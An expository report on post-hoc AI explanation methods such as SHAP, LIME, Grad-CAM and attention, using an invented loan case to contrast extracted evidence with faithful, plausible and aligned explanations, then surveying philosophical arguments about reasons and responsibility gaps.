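# Extracted evidence and faithful explanations: why the outputs of post-hoc AI explanation methods do not by themselves give people reasons

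## What post-hoc explanation methods produce and who receives it

People apply post-hoc explanation methods to a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to account for its outputs. A bank can use one on a model that scores loan applicants, and a hospital can use one on a model that analyses scans. Depending on the method, the result is a list of scores, a coloured image, a text with some words shaded, or a statement of what would have changed the output. Most of the well-known methods date from 2016 and 2017, and businesses now commonly use them. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, cites a survey of British financial firms in which feature importance scores and SHAP, a method from 2017, were the most widely used.

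The people who receive these results usually want to know why the model gave a particular output, such as why it rated an applicant a bad risk or classified part of a scan as a tumour. Whether the results answer that question depends on what a trained model is and what the methods extract from it.

### Why nobody can simply read a trained model

A model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as the facts on a loan application, and returns an output, such as an estimated probability that the applicant will default. Its builders choose the general form of the function and leave a set of numbers in it, called parameters, to be set by training. Training is an automatic search for parameter values that make the outputs fit a large body of past cases. The model's owner can print out every parameter, but the printout does not help people understand why the model returned a particular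 output.

Anyone who can see the weights of a linear model can see how it works, because it multiplies each input feature by one weight and adds up the products. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on a blog for Bank of England staff, compared a linear model with a machine-learned one, using data from 6 million British mortgages. When they charted predicted default risk against interest rate, the linear model gave a straight line and the machine-learned model gave scattered dots that went up and down. A reader who wants to know what the linear model would predict at an interest rate of 10%, which is higher than any on the chart, can extend the line, but the only way to find out what the machine-learned model would predict is to test it.

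Neural networks, the models behind most current AI, are harder still to understand. They pass the input through many layers of transformations, and quite different transformations can produce the same output. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of zebras from pictures of salmon. The network might use stripes and gills, or savannah and river, and its answers on ordinary pictures would be the same. Size adds to the difficulty. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model now several generations old, had 175 billion parameters, while according to one theory of human understanding that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, our limit is about seven rules.

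A full record of the computation would not settle the matter either. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s ran on handwritten rules, so their builders could print an exact trace of each conclusion. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) recall in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that developers often found these traces hard to interpret and users mostly found them unintelligible. The activations of artificial neurons are even less intelligible, which makes it attractive to leave the model as it is and extract something smaller from it.

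### What the main methods return

**SHAP** comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It is a feature attribution method, meaning that it returns a score for each part of the input, and it takes its scores from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. Imagine revealing the facts of a case one at a time, and noting how far the expected output moves when a given fact comes to light. The size of that move depends on which facts are already on the table, so SHAP averages it over every possible order of revealing them. In symbols, the score of feature *i*, its Shapley value, is

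$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. When no features are known, *v* is the model's average output. That average plus all the scores equals the output for this case, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that only one additive division has this property while also giving a missing feature a score of zero and never giving a feature a lower score in a second model where its effect is at least as large. Exact values take a lot of computation, so software estimates them, often by assuming that the features are independent, which is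 seldom true of, say, income and postcode.

**LIME**, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. The user sees the linear model's weights. They describe how the model being explained behaves near that input, and a feature that matters there may not matter elsewhere.

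**Gradient heatmaps** use a different quantity, the gradient, which measures how much an output would change if a value inside the network changed very slightly. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compute the gradients of one class score, such as "cat", at the last layer that still keeps track of position in an image network. They use these gradients to weight that layer's activations, then add the weighted activations to make a coarse heatmap, 14 cells by 14 in some standard networks, which is laid over the photograph. They concede that the map easily locates a cat but doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat", so they combine it with a finer method that brings out the stripes and pointed ears.

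**Attention weights** are numbers, adding up to one, that many language models already use to set how much each word contributes to the next step of the computation. Readers may take a large weight as a sign that the word was important. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) took a hostile film review that a model had scored 0.01, very negative, with much of its attention on the word "waste". They then constructed a different set of weights that stressed "was" instead, and the score remained 0.01. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that whether attention is explanation depends on how one defines explanation, and that such substitute weights did badly on a simple diagnostic test they had devised.

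**Counterfactual explanations** identify a change to the input, usually the smallest, that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. They see it as an advantage that such a statement describes only the external facts on which the decision depended, not the model's internal state. Several counterfactuals can be true of one decision, so someone has to choose which to report.

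### An invented loan application

In an invented case, a lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will default. Its average estimate over all applicants is 0.20. For one applicant it returns 0.62, and the lender refuses the loan. SHAP divides the 0.42 difference as follows.

| Item | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | | 0.20 |
| Debt ratio (debt payments as a share of income) | +0.25 | 0.45 |
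| Short credit history | +0.12 | 0.57 |
| Postcode | +0.08 | 0.65 |
| Income | −0.03 | 0.62 |

The four contributions sum to +0.42, the difference between 0.20 and 0.62. Local accuracy requires only that the sum match this difference, so any other four numbers that sum to 0.42 would also satisfy it. Shapley's rule gives these four because of its other properties, which may or may not match what the applicant is asking.

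A figure like +0.25 is an average over the orders in which the features can be revealed. Four features have 24 possible orders, and the debt ratio takes each of the four positions in a quarter of them. Suppose that revealing the debt ratio raises the expected risk by 0.16 when it comes first, and by an average of 0.22 when it comes second, 0.28 when it comes third and 0.34 when it comes last. The mean of these four numbers is 0.25. In this model, a high debt ratio raises the expected risk about twice as much when the other three features are already known as when none are. But a model in which the debt ratio added 0.25 at every position would give the same entry in the table.

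### Who asks, and what they ask

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that asking whether a system is interpretable makes little sense without specifying to whom. They distinguish six roles: those who create the system, those who operate it, those who make decisions with it, those affected by the decisions, those whose data was used to train it, and those who examine it from outside. A loan application involves all six, and people in these roles can have very different questions about the system.

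| Recipient | Question | Do the four contributions answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Which facts about me raised my score? | Yes, by comparison with the average, if the attribution is faithful |
| Applicant | What would I have to change to get the loan? | No |
| Applicant | Do I have grounds to contest the refusal? | At most a lead, from the postcode |
| Loan officer | Is 0.62 a sound estimate for this person? | No, though an absurd entry would be a warning |
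| Loan officer | What should I tell the applicant? | Only in part |
| Developer | Has the model learned a pattern that will fail on new applicants? | Sometimes, over many cases |
| Developer | How does the model combine debt with credit history? | No |
| Regulator | How does the model treat applicants in general? | Not from one case |
| Regulator | Does the postcode stand in for something the law protects? | No |
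| Regulator | What will the model do when conditions change? | No |

The applicant's second question is the one most likely to be answered wrongly in practice, because debt ratio has the largest number in the table and people may wrongly infer that paying off debt is the way to get a loan. The +0.25 compares this applicant with the average applicant. It does not give the fall in risk that would follow from paying off half the debt, and the table does not include the score at which the lender approves a loan. Someone would have to run the model again on altered figures, which is how one obtains a counterfactual. The lender may be reluctant to do this because, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, an applicant who understands the system well may be able to game it. The lender's interest in explaining can therefore conflict with the applicant's interest in knowing.

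The loan officer is better placed to judge the explanation, because the officer knows something about lending. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has flu. The screen lists sneezing and headache in favour of the prediction and the absence of fatigue against it. The doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge and decide whether to trust the prediction. An officer can do the same with debts and credit histories, and would be right to question the score if the application's reference number contributed heavily to it. But the table does not show that 0.62 is right, because SHAP would divide a mistaken score in the same way.

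There is good evidence that developers benefit most from these methods. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94% of messages it had not seen in training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Most people would have been satisfied with the accuracy figure, which did not reveal this problem. Developers looking for faults often need only a clue that they can then test.

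A regulator wants to know about the whole model. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, make the same distinction between a physician, who needs an explanation of one patient's prediction, and a scientist, who needs the pattern across the data. Averaging the explanations of single predictions partly meets the regulator's need. Jung and Bracke combined the results for thousands of single mortgages and found that their simple and complex models had much the same main drivers, with a few exceptions such as the importance of the interest rate. They think the hardest question to answer fully is how a model will behave on new kinds of data. A different difficulty is that the postcode's entry would be +0.08 whether the postcode carried information about local house prices or about the ethnic make-up of the district. That difference matters a great deal to a regulator checking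 whether a lender has met its legal duties.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

So far we have assumed that the four numbers correctly describe what the model did. Whether they do is a separate question from whether they make sense to the reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the two questions using terms from earlier work. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other.

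People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful or only plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to check an explanation against it would not have needed the explanation, so a panel that rates explanations is rating plausibility. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlighted words had no connection with how the model worked.

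Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, they write, this may be the worst case. Suppose, in the loan example, that the model gave the applicant a high score mainly because of the postcode, but the lender's software put debt ratio at the top. Everyone finds debt a sensible ground for refusal. The applicant spends a year paying it off, applies again, and gets nearly the same score. The officer defends the refusal in good faith, and the regulator sees a small entry for postcode and looks no further. If the software had put the reference number at the top, somebody would have asked questions. An unfaithful explanation that looks wrong tends to get caught, and a faithful one that looks wrong, like the list with "Posting"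 in it, exposes a fault in the model. Only an explanation that is both plausible and unfaithful discourages the checking that would have uncovered the problem.

Researchers disagree about how much plausibility should count. In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the person asking wants to understand how the decision came about, not to be persuaded that it was correct. A system built to be convincing is therefore built for a different purpose from the user's, and they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. Rizzo and colleagues consider plausibility important but not indispensable. This milder view has some merit, since people will probably not use an explanation that strikes them as nonsense, however accurate it is. But it seems right to put faithfulness first, because a convincing explanation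 helps no one unless it is faithful.

Demanding perfect faithfulness from post-hoc methods would be unfair, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found. Post-hoc methods should be judged by the standard they propose instead, which is whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs.

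Rizzo and colleagues define an explanation as an answer to a user's why-question. In their terms, the SHAP computation is an evidence extractor, and "the model scored this applicant high mainly because of debt" is an interpretation of the evidence it returned. The lender's software performs the computation, but somebody has to make the claim and have grounds for it. A post-hoc method returns scores, a heatmap or an altered case. The central question is therefore what else must be true, and what else someone must supply, before the person who asked has a true and understandable answer to why the model decided as it did.

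## The distinction between extracted evidence and an explanation

The loan applicant in the invented case asked a question and received four numbers. In a framework first posted in December 2022, Rizzo and colleagues try to specify what someone must add to such numbers to turn them into an answer. They say existing definitions of "explanation" do not identify its components or how these fit together, so they propose a definition with separate parts, each of which people can check. They expect other researchers to improve on it.

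### The parts of an explanation

In the framework, a model *M* takes an input *x* and returns an output *ŷ* through a chain of steps, such as the layers of a neural network. Different functions could give the same result at a step, so an account of the step is a guess about which function the model learned.

An **evidence extractor**, written ξ, is a computation that fetches information about the model, the input, the output or some combination of them. What it returns is the evidence *e*:

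$$e=\xi(x,\hat y,M)$$

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, is an extractor, and the gradients are the evidence it produces. If someone fits a small decision tree to imitate a large model, the tree is the evidence.

An **interpretation** is a function *g* that gives the evidence a meaning. The **explanation** *E* is what *g* returns, provided that it answers a why-question that a user has asked:

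$$E=g(e,x,\hat y,M)$$

An account of the whole model omits *x* and *ŷ*, so the formula becomes *E* = *g*(*e*, *M*). Rizzo and colleagues describe *g* as a hypothesis about the role that the evidence plays in the model's computation, although the notation makes it look like a piece of software. Like a good experimental hypothesis, it should be testable and make clear what depends on what. They write that evidence by itself has "no inherent meaning". Rizzo's doctoral thesis, *Reconciling Theory and Practice in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which contains a newer version of the framework, gives the example of a regression model with a large positive coefficient on age. The coefficient is only a number until a user takes it to mean that age substantially influences the outcome.

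**Explanatory potential**, written ε(*e*), is how much of the model a given kind of evidence can explain. One can assess it by counting the model's steps that the evidence bears on, or by estimating how much of each step it bears on. The last part is the **user interface**, the text, chart or other format in which the user receives the explanation. A good interface makes the explanation understandable, but it cannot make up for evidence with low explanatory potential. For example, attention weights concern only some of a model's steps, so an explanation built on them cannot cover the others.

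In this scheme faithfulness is first of all a property of the interpretation. Rizzo and colleagues write φ*ᵢ* for how accurately *g* describes what the model does at step *i* (this φ has nothing to do with the φ of a Shapley value). For the explanation as a whole they suggest a weighted sum over the set *I* of steps that the evidence bears on:

$$\Phi=\sum_{i\in I}\epsilon_i\,\phi_i$$

An accurate claim about a large part of the model thus adds more to the score than an equally accurate claim about a small part.

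Developers can ensure faithfulness in advance by restricting the functions a model can learn, so that a chosen interpretation has to be true of it. People apply post-hoc methods after the model has been trained, so they have to propose an interpretation and then test it. Rizzo and colleagues call this a naive strategy of trial and error.

### Four methods in these terms

Rizzo and colleagues apply the scheme to several well-known methods, and also to linear regression, which most people regard as needing no explanation method.

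| Method | Evidence | Usual interpretation | Test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | The weight on each word | Words with larger weights mattered more to the output | Change the weights and see whether the output changes |
| Grad-CAM | Activations in a late layer, and the gradients of a class score | Bright regions influenced the class score most | Cover parts of the image and compare the effect with the heatmap |
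| SHAP | The model's outputs for altered copies of the input | Near this input, the model behaves like a sum of one contribution per feature | Three axioms, with a proof that only SHAP satisfies them all |
| Linear regression | The coefficients | Features with larger coefficients contribute more | None needed, in their view, if the features share a common scale |

**Attention.** In the simplest case, the model turns each word *j* into a vector, multiplies the vector by its attention weight α*ⱼ*, adds up the results, and decodes the sum into an output. The weights are usually interpreted as showing which words mattered to the output, but that also depends on what the decoder does with the sum. In 2022 Rizzo and colleagues wrote that research had "disproved" this interpretation. The thesis calls the matter contested, which is fairer, given Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to Jain and Wallace. Even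 if this interpretation is wrong, the weights are still correct as numbers, and a different claim about them might be true.

**Grad-CAM.** The thesis gives the computation in full. Let *Aᵏ* be the *k*-th grid of activations in the chosen layer, *yᶜ* the model's score for class *c*, and *Z* the number of cells in a grid. Then

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

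The weight α is the average gradient over one grid, and the heatmap *Lᶜ* is the weighted sum of the grids after ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. A dark patch on the heatmap can therefore mean either that this part of the photograph had no bearing on "cat" or that it counted against "cat". A doctor who assumes that the dark parts of a scan's heatmap are irrelevant is adding an interpretation that the heatmap does not support. The usual test is to cover parts of the image and check whether the output changes most when the bright regions are covered. According to the thesis, the result may vary between networks and between layers of one network, so a good result for one model does not guarantee a good result for another.

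The coefficients of a linear regression have the maximum explanatory potential, because they describe the model completely. Rizzo and colleagues nevertheless reject the common label "intrinsically interpretable", because someone still has to interpret the coefficients, and a person without training may be unable to. They do not question that the interpretation in the table is faithful once the features share a scale. This seems overconfident, partly because of suppressor variables, which can have a large coefficient only because they cancel out noise in another feature.

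A simpler problem is that the interpretation can be wrong about the person who asks. Suppose that a linear model scores risk from debt ratio, with a coefficient of 0.9, and shortness of credit history, with a coefficient of 0.2, both measured in standard deviations from the average. An applicant has an average debt ratio and a credit history three standard deviations shorter than average. Although debt has a much larger coefficient, it contributes 0.9 × 0 = 0 to this applicant's score, while credit history contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Rizzo and colleagues distinguish global evidence, which holds for all inputs, from local evidence, which is about one input. A coefficient is global evidence, but the applicant is asking about one input, so answering the question also requires *x*, the facts of the case.

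### One printout from two different rules

SHAP produces local evidence, but its scores do not by themselves show how to interpret them. Suppose two lenders base their decisions on whether an applicant has high debt and whether the applicant has a short credit history. Each fact is coded as 1 if true and 0 if false, and an output of 1 means refusal. One lender refuses only applicants with both high debt and a short history (an AND rule). The other refuses applicants with at least one of the two (an OR rule). Both lenders refuse an applicant who has high debt and a short history.

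To keep the arithmetic short, this example compares the applicant with a baseline applicant who has neither problem, rather than with the average applicant. A fact that SHAP has not yet revealed therefore counts as 0.

| Facts revealed | Output, AND rule | Output, OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| High debt only | 0 | 1 |
| Short history only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the AND rule, revealing the debt first changes nothing, and revealing it second raises the output by 1, so the average is 0.5. Under the OR rule, revealing the debt first raises the output by 1, and revealing it second changes nothing, so the average is again 0.5. The same is true of the credit history. Both lenders therefore give the applicant the same printout, with 0.5 for debt and 0.5 for history.

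But the applicant needs to do different things in the two cases. Paying off the debt gets the applicant the loan under the AND rule, while under the OR rule the applicant is still refused.

A little algebra shows where the information goes. Let *t* be the output when only one of the two facts is true. A fact adds *t* if it comes first and 1 − *t* if it comes second, so its Shapley value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,t+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-t)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

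whatever *t* may be. The applicant who wonders whether to pay off the debt is asking for *t*, and *t* cancels.

The example does depend, in a sense, on the choice of baseline. If the comparison is instead with the average over the four possible kinds of applicant, all equally common, each fact gets 0.375 under the AND rule and 0.125 under the OR rule. But a model that computes 0.75 × debt + 0.75 × history − 0.5 then gives the same printout as the AND rule. Both have an average output of 0.25, an output of 1 for this applicant and a contribution of 0.375 from each fact. Paying off the debt would lower the output to 0 under the AND rule, but only to 0.25 under the other model. Changing the baseline cannot fix this, because a rule about two yes-or-no facts has four outputs, and the printout has only three numbers: an average and two contributions.

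The SHAP scores are correct for both lenders, since each fact accounts for half of the output when averaged over the orders in which the facts can be revealed. But each fact was necessary for the refusal only with the AND lender, and sufficient only with the OR lender. Any of these three statements would be a natural way to put "debt 0.5, history 0.5" into words. The formula for an explanation allows for this, because *g* takes the model *M* as well as the evidence *e*, so the same scores can lead to different explanations of different models. An applicant who has only the printout, however, cannot consult *M*.

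### Where evidence stops and interpretation starts

The example treated the scores as the evidence, but in Rizzo and colleagues' account of SHAP, the evidence is the set of outputs that the model returned for altered copies of the input. They regard the additive model, from which the scores come, as already an interpretation. By their definition, the two lenders' evidence differs, because the middle rows of the table contain zeros for one lender and ones for the other. Those rows contained the information the applicant needed, which was lost when the outputs were summarised as a sum.

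In 2025, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues published a longer version, *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, in a medical research journal. It distinguishes raw evidence, which comes from the AI model, from processed evidence, which comes from the explanation tool. The same 0.5 can therefore count as part of an interpretation or as processed evidence.

Whether SHAP scores are plain evidence or already an interpretation affects who has to answer for a mistake. If they are plain evidence, the lender can reply that its figures were correct and the applicant misread them. If choosing an additive summary is already interpretation, then whoever chose SHAP has assumed that a sum describes the model well enough for the purpose, and should be ready to defend that assumption. The second view seems closer to the truth, even though this report prefers to call the scores evidence.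 It also suggests that lenders could easily improve what they give applicants by including some of the sampled outputs along with the scores, such as the model's output for the same person without the debt.

SHAP's axioms also do not settle how to read the scores. Rizzo and colleagues count Lundberg and Lee's proof as a "requirements-based" test of faithfulness. But the scores of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy the axioms for both lenders. Someone who takes these scores to mean that each fact was necessary is right about only one of the lenders, and the axioms do not show which.

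Explanatory potential is the weakest part of the framework. For attention, Rizzo and colleagues measure it as the share of the model's parameters that belong to the attention layer, and they treat Grad-CAM similarly. This is a crude measure of influence, because a model could have one parameter that overrides all the others for certain applicants and millions that hardly affect any output. The share is also the same for every input, although a layer may determine one output and make no difference to another.

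For SHAP they change the unit, dividing the number of predictions the software sampled by the number it could have sampled. In the 2022 paper, the number of possible samples may be infinite, which gives any real sample a potential of zero. By their own definition, an explanation needs a potential above zero to be faithful. The thesis instead divides by the number of possible subsets of the features. The loan applicant's four features have 16 subsets, and a computer can easily try them all. SHAP then reaches a potential of 1, which suggests complete coverage, although nobody has examined any of the model's parameters. Potentials measured in such different units can't be used to judge which of two methods explains more.

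The sum Φ can also hide one badly misleading part. Suppose an explanation concerns three steps of a model, with potentials of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. It describes the two larger steps with an accuracy of 0.9 and is completely wrong about the small one. Its score is 0.45 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.81, the same as that of a second explanation with an accuracy of 0.81 on every step. If the model uses the postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity in the small step, a regulator would much rather have the second explanation. Since accuracy cannot fall below zero, a false claim about a step also lowers the score no more than saying nothing about it. Rizzo and colleagues offer the sum only as one possible definition. Their framework is more useful without it, as a way of asking what someone is claiming about which part of the model, and how anyone has tested that claim.

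### Faithful explanations that still mislead

People seldom arrive at an interpretation by careful testing. Rizzo and colleagues draw on Tim Miller's survey of social science research on explanation, which reports that people explain one another's behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, whether or not these were its real causes. Miller calls this social attribution. People extend it to things that have no intentions. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes.

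Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show how this habit can mislead people even when an explanation is faithful. They study text classifiers in which a selector picks out some of the words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The user sees the selected words as highlights. These highlights are part of how the model works, not a post-hoc addition, and researchers had accepted them as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input.

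In one invented case, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned a correlation between the word "Iran" and negative reviews. Its developers have also trained it to imitate human highlights, and people avoid giving a country's name as grounds for a bad review. So it passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which classifies the review as negative. If the reviewer had written "Hawaii" instead of "Iran", the result would have been positive. The predictor did receive only the word "disappointed", but the user will wrongly conclude that this word determined the result.

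A selector can also reveal the answer through the pattern of the highlights, for instance by choosing words near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. The predictor could then classify the reviews without using what the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether real systems leave room for it, they trained a separate classifier to recover a model's decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. On film reviews, where guessing would be right half the time, the classifier reached 69% for one of the models. On news articles in four categories, where guessing would give 25%, it reached between 35% and 42% for the three models they tested. The patterns therefore carry information about the answer, and nothing in the design stops a predictor from using it, though Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the results do not prove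 that the predictors did.

They conclude that faithfulness is not enough. An explanation method has **aligned faithfulness** if it accurately describes how the model reached its decision and the model also behaves as people will naturally take the explanation to imply. People may take highlights for a summary the model made before deciding, or for supporting evidence it picked out afterwards, but the select-then-predict design does not guarantee that they are either. Rizzo and colleagues add that only an interpretation can be aligned or misaligned, because evidence has no meaning until someone interprets it.

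To fix this, Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor classifies the full text, the selector then picks out some words, and the system verifies that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. This guarantees that the selected words support the decision, though the decision may have rested on more than those words.

If the selector looked for the fewest facts that still produce a refusal, this procedure would improve on SHAP by letting the applicant tell the two lenders apart. It would have to show both facts under the AND rule and could show just one under the OR rule. Still, an applicant who saw only "high debt" from the OR lender might well pay off the debt and be surprised by a second refusal. The highlight shows what was sufficient for the refusal, but the applicant would have read it as advice on how to get the loan. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that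 alignment depends on how people use an explanation, so no single design can be aligned for everyone.

### Attributions and statistics

Calderon and Reichart also start from Miller, but take from him a distinction between attribution and explanation. Attribution means extracting causes and relationships. Explanation also involves selecting some of them, putting them in context and presenting them to someone. In their example, computing SHAP values is only extraction, whereas plotting them and giving people guidance on how to read the plots is an explanation. The guidance matters most, because a plot of the two lenders' scores would show two equal bars in both cases and be as ambiguous as the numbers.

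Rizzo and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether the claim about the model is true, whereas Calderon and Reichart distinguish an explanation by its communication. They observe that most research on language models deals with extracting insights rather than conveying them. An explanation needs both truth and communication, since a lender could present an attribution clearly but give a false account of what it means, and a developer could have a true account that no applicant understands. Calderon and Reichart also point out that some people need only the evidence. A regulator who only has to check that a model performs equally well for two groups can compare the figures without knowing the cause of any single decision.

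Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, think that the whole field would do better to regard its products as statistics. A statistic in the ordinary sense, such as a mean, reduces a large set of data to one or a few numbers. Post-hoc methods do the same to a function. Bordt and colleagues define a statistic of a function as a rule *F* that takes a model *f*, a distribution of data *D* and a particular case *x*, and returns a list of *k* numbers:

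$$F(f,D,x)=(s_1,\ldots,s_k)$$

SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM fit this definition, and so do a model's error rate and the usual measures of fairness. People have to establish separately whether any of these is faithful or useful.

A statistic has an interpretation, as the term is used here, if it makes an intuitive concept precise and its relation to that concept is clear. Counterfactual explanations meet this definition because they correspond to the question of what would have to change to get a different prediction. Most feature attribution methods do not meet it. They are all supposed to identify the features that are important for a prediction, but they give very different results for the same prediction, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

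That argument doesn't rule out any single method, since one might measure importance correctly while the others don't. SHAP even has the kind of support that Bordt and colleagues recommend, an "argument by derivation", which lists the properties that any good formal version of a concept must have and proves that only one candidate has them all. Lundberg and Lee's proof has this form. The example of the two lenders suggests a better reason for doubt, which is that "important" has several meanings. A fact can be important because it was necessary, because it was sufficient, or because it accounts for a large share of the output on average. SHAP formalizes the last of these, which is a real meaning of "important" but not the one most applicants have in mind.

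This problem is familiar in statistics. A *p*-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if a given hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, is true. People often mistake it for the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues find similar errors in the use of post-hoc methods, such as assuming that a feature with a score of zero was irrelevant, or that a model is fair because a protected characteristic scored zero. If trained scientists misread *p*-values, loan applicants will probably misread Shapley values without help.

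Based on this comparison, they advise researchers who propose a method to say which specific questions it can answer. They also advise people to use an existing statistic for a property where there is one. For example, a regulator worried about discrimination should apply a fairness measure rather than try to infer fairness from attributions. Attributions may still help developers work out why a model is unfair. Bordt and colleagues expect most post-hoc methods, except counterfactuals, to be useful mainly to people trained in data science. Rizzo and colleagues are more hopeful about other users, and want developers to involve these users in designing explanations from the start.

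Bordt and colleagues think that a model's explanations only superficially resemble those that people give of their own behaviour. They see the main alternative to their position as the view that the two should be alike, so that one could understand a model much as one understands a person who states the factors behind a decision. They suspect that researchers encouraged this comparison by choosing the word "explanation".

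## Philosophical arguments on whether a model has reasons to give

Some philosophers accept the comparison between a model and a person explaining a decision, and want explanation methods to report the model's reasons. Others deny that a model has any reasons to report. Both sides rely on distinctions that philosophers first drew about human action.

### Causes, motivating reasons and normative reasons

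Suppose a loan officer working without software refuses an applicant because debt payments take up too much of the applicant's income. The refusal has many causes, perhaps including the officer's training, the order of the papers in the file and a bad night's sleep. A **motivating reason** is a consideration that the person deciding took to count in favour of the decision, here the size of the debt payments. A **normative reason** is a fact that actually counts for or against a decision. If the applicant cleared the debt last week and the file is out of date, the debt payments were the officer's motivating reason for refusing but not a normative reason to refuse.

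*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a philosophical study of what AI outputs mean, repeats an example by the philosopher Maria Alvarez that separates motivating reasons from other facts that explain an action. John learns that Peter has betrayed him, and punches him. John's knowledge of the betrayal explains the punch, but his reason for punching Peter was that Peter had betrayed him, not a fact about his own mind.

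A **reason explanation** explains a decision by its motivating reasons. SHAP's +0.25 for debt ratio is not a reason explanation until somebody adds that the model treated the debt as a point against the applicant. That addition is an interpretation in the sense of Rizzo and colleagues, and it needs its own support. Whether the debt is a good ground for refusing this applicant is a normative question that depends on facts about lending and fairness, not on the model's computation.

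*Making AI Intelligible* also points out that people need to know what a system's output means before they can ask for the reasons behind it. An output of 0.62 for a loan applicant might mean that the applicant is more likely than not to default, or only that 62% of similar past applicants did. Reasons for the second claim may not support the first, because this applicant may differ from the others in a way that the application form leaves out.

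### The argument from responsibility

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) makes the fullest case for reason-giving AI. In its example, a human resources manager named Herbert rejects a job applicant, April, because she is a Black woman. April can blame Herbert and take legal action against him. If the company instead uses a fully automated system that ranks April last because of her race and gender, the harm to her is the same, but no person rejected her. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

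Baum and colleagues give two arguments for closing the gap. People who can expect blame have an incentive to decide carefully. April also has a claim to justice that a victim of a natural disaster lacks, because people built and installed the system that harmed her. Blaming its developers or buyers often won't close the gap, because many people contributed to the system and they may have had no way to foresee its bias, partly because developers often lack data on characteristics such as sexual orientation. The developers may even have built the least biased system possible, in which case they did nothing wrong by building it. The company therefore needs a person to make the final decision. This requirement doesn't apply where there is too little time, as in some driving emergencies, or little at stake, as with film recommendations.

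That person must also know what he is doing. Someone who turns on a light and, because of a fault nobody could foresee, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert follows a recommendation from an accredited system whose bias he cannot detect, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. An explanation could enable him to know. Even if it showed that the system relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college is historically Black and start checking how the system ranks similar candidates.

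Baum and colleagues' second argument concerns disagreement between Herbert and the system. Herbert has put April among his top three candidates because of her experience, her grades from Yale, a foreign language and work abroad, but the system leaves her out of its top three. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with exactly this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. If Herbert can't tell which, his choice is arbitrary whatever he does. Without explanations, the system is therefore useless when it agrees with him and undermines the responsibility he is there to bear when it disagrees. Baum and colleagues concede that a good track record might settle some of these cases, but it is often hard to tell whether a hiring decision was a success.

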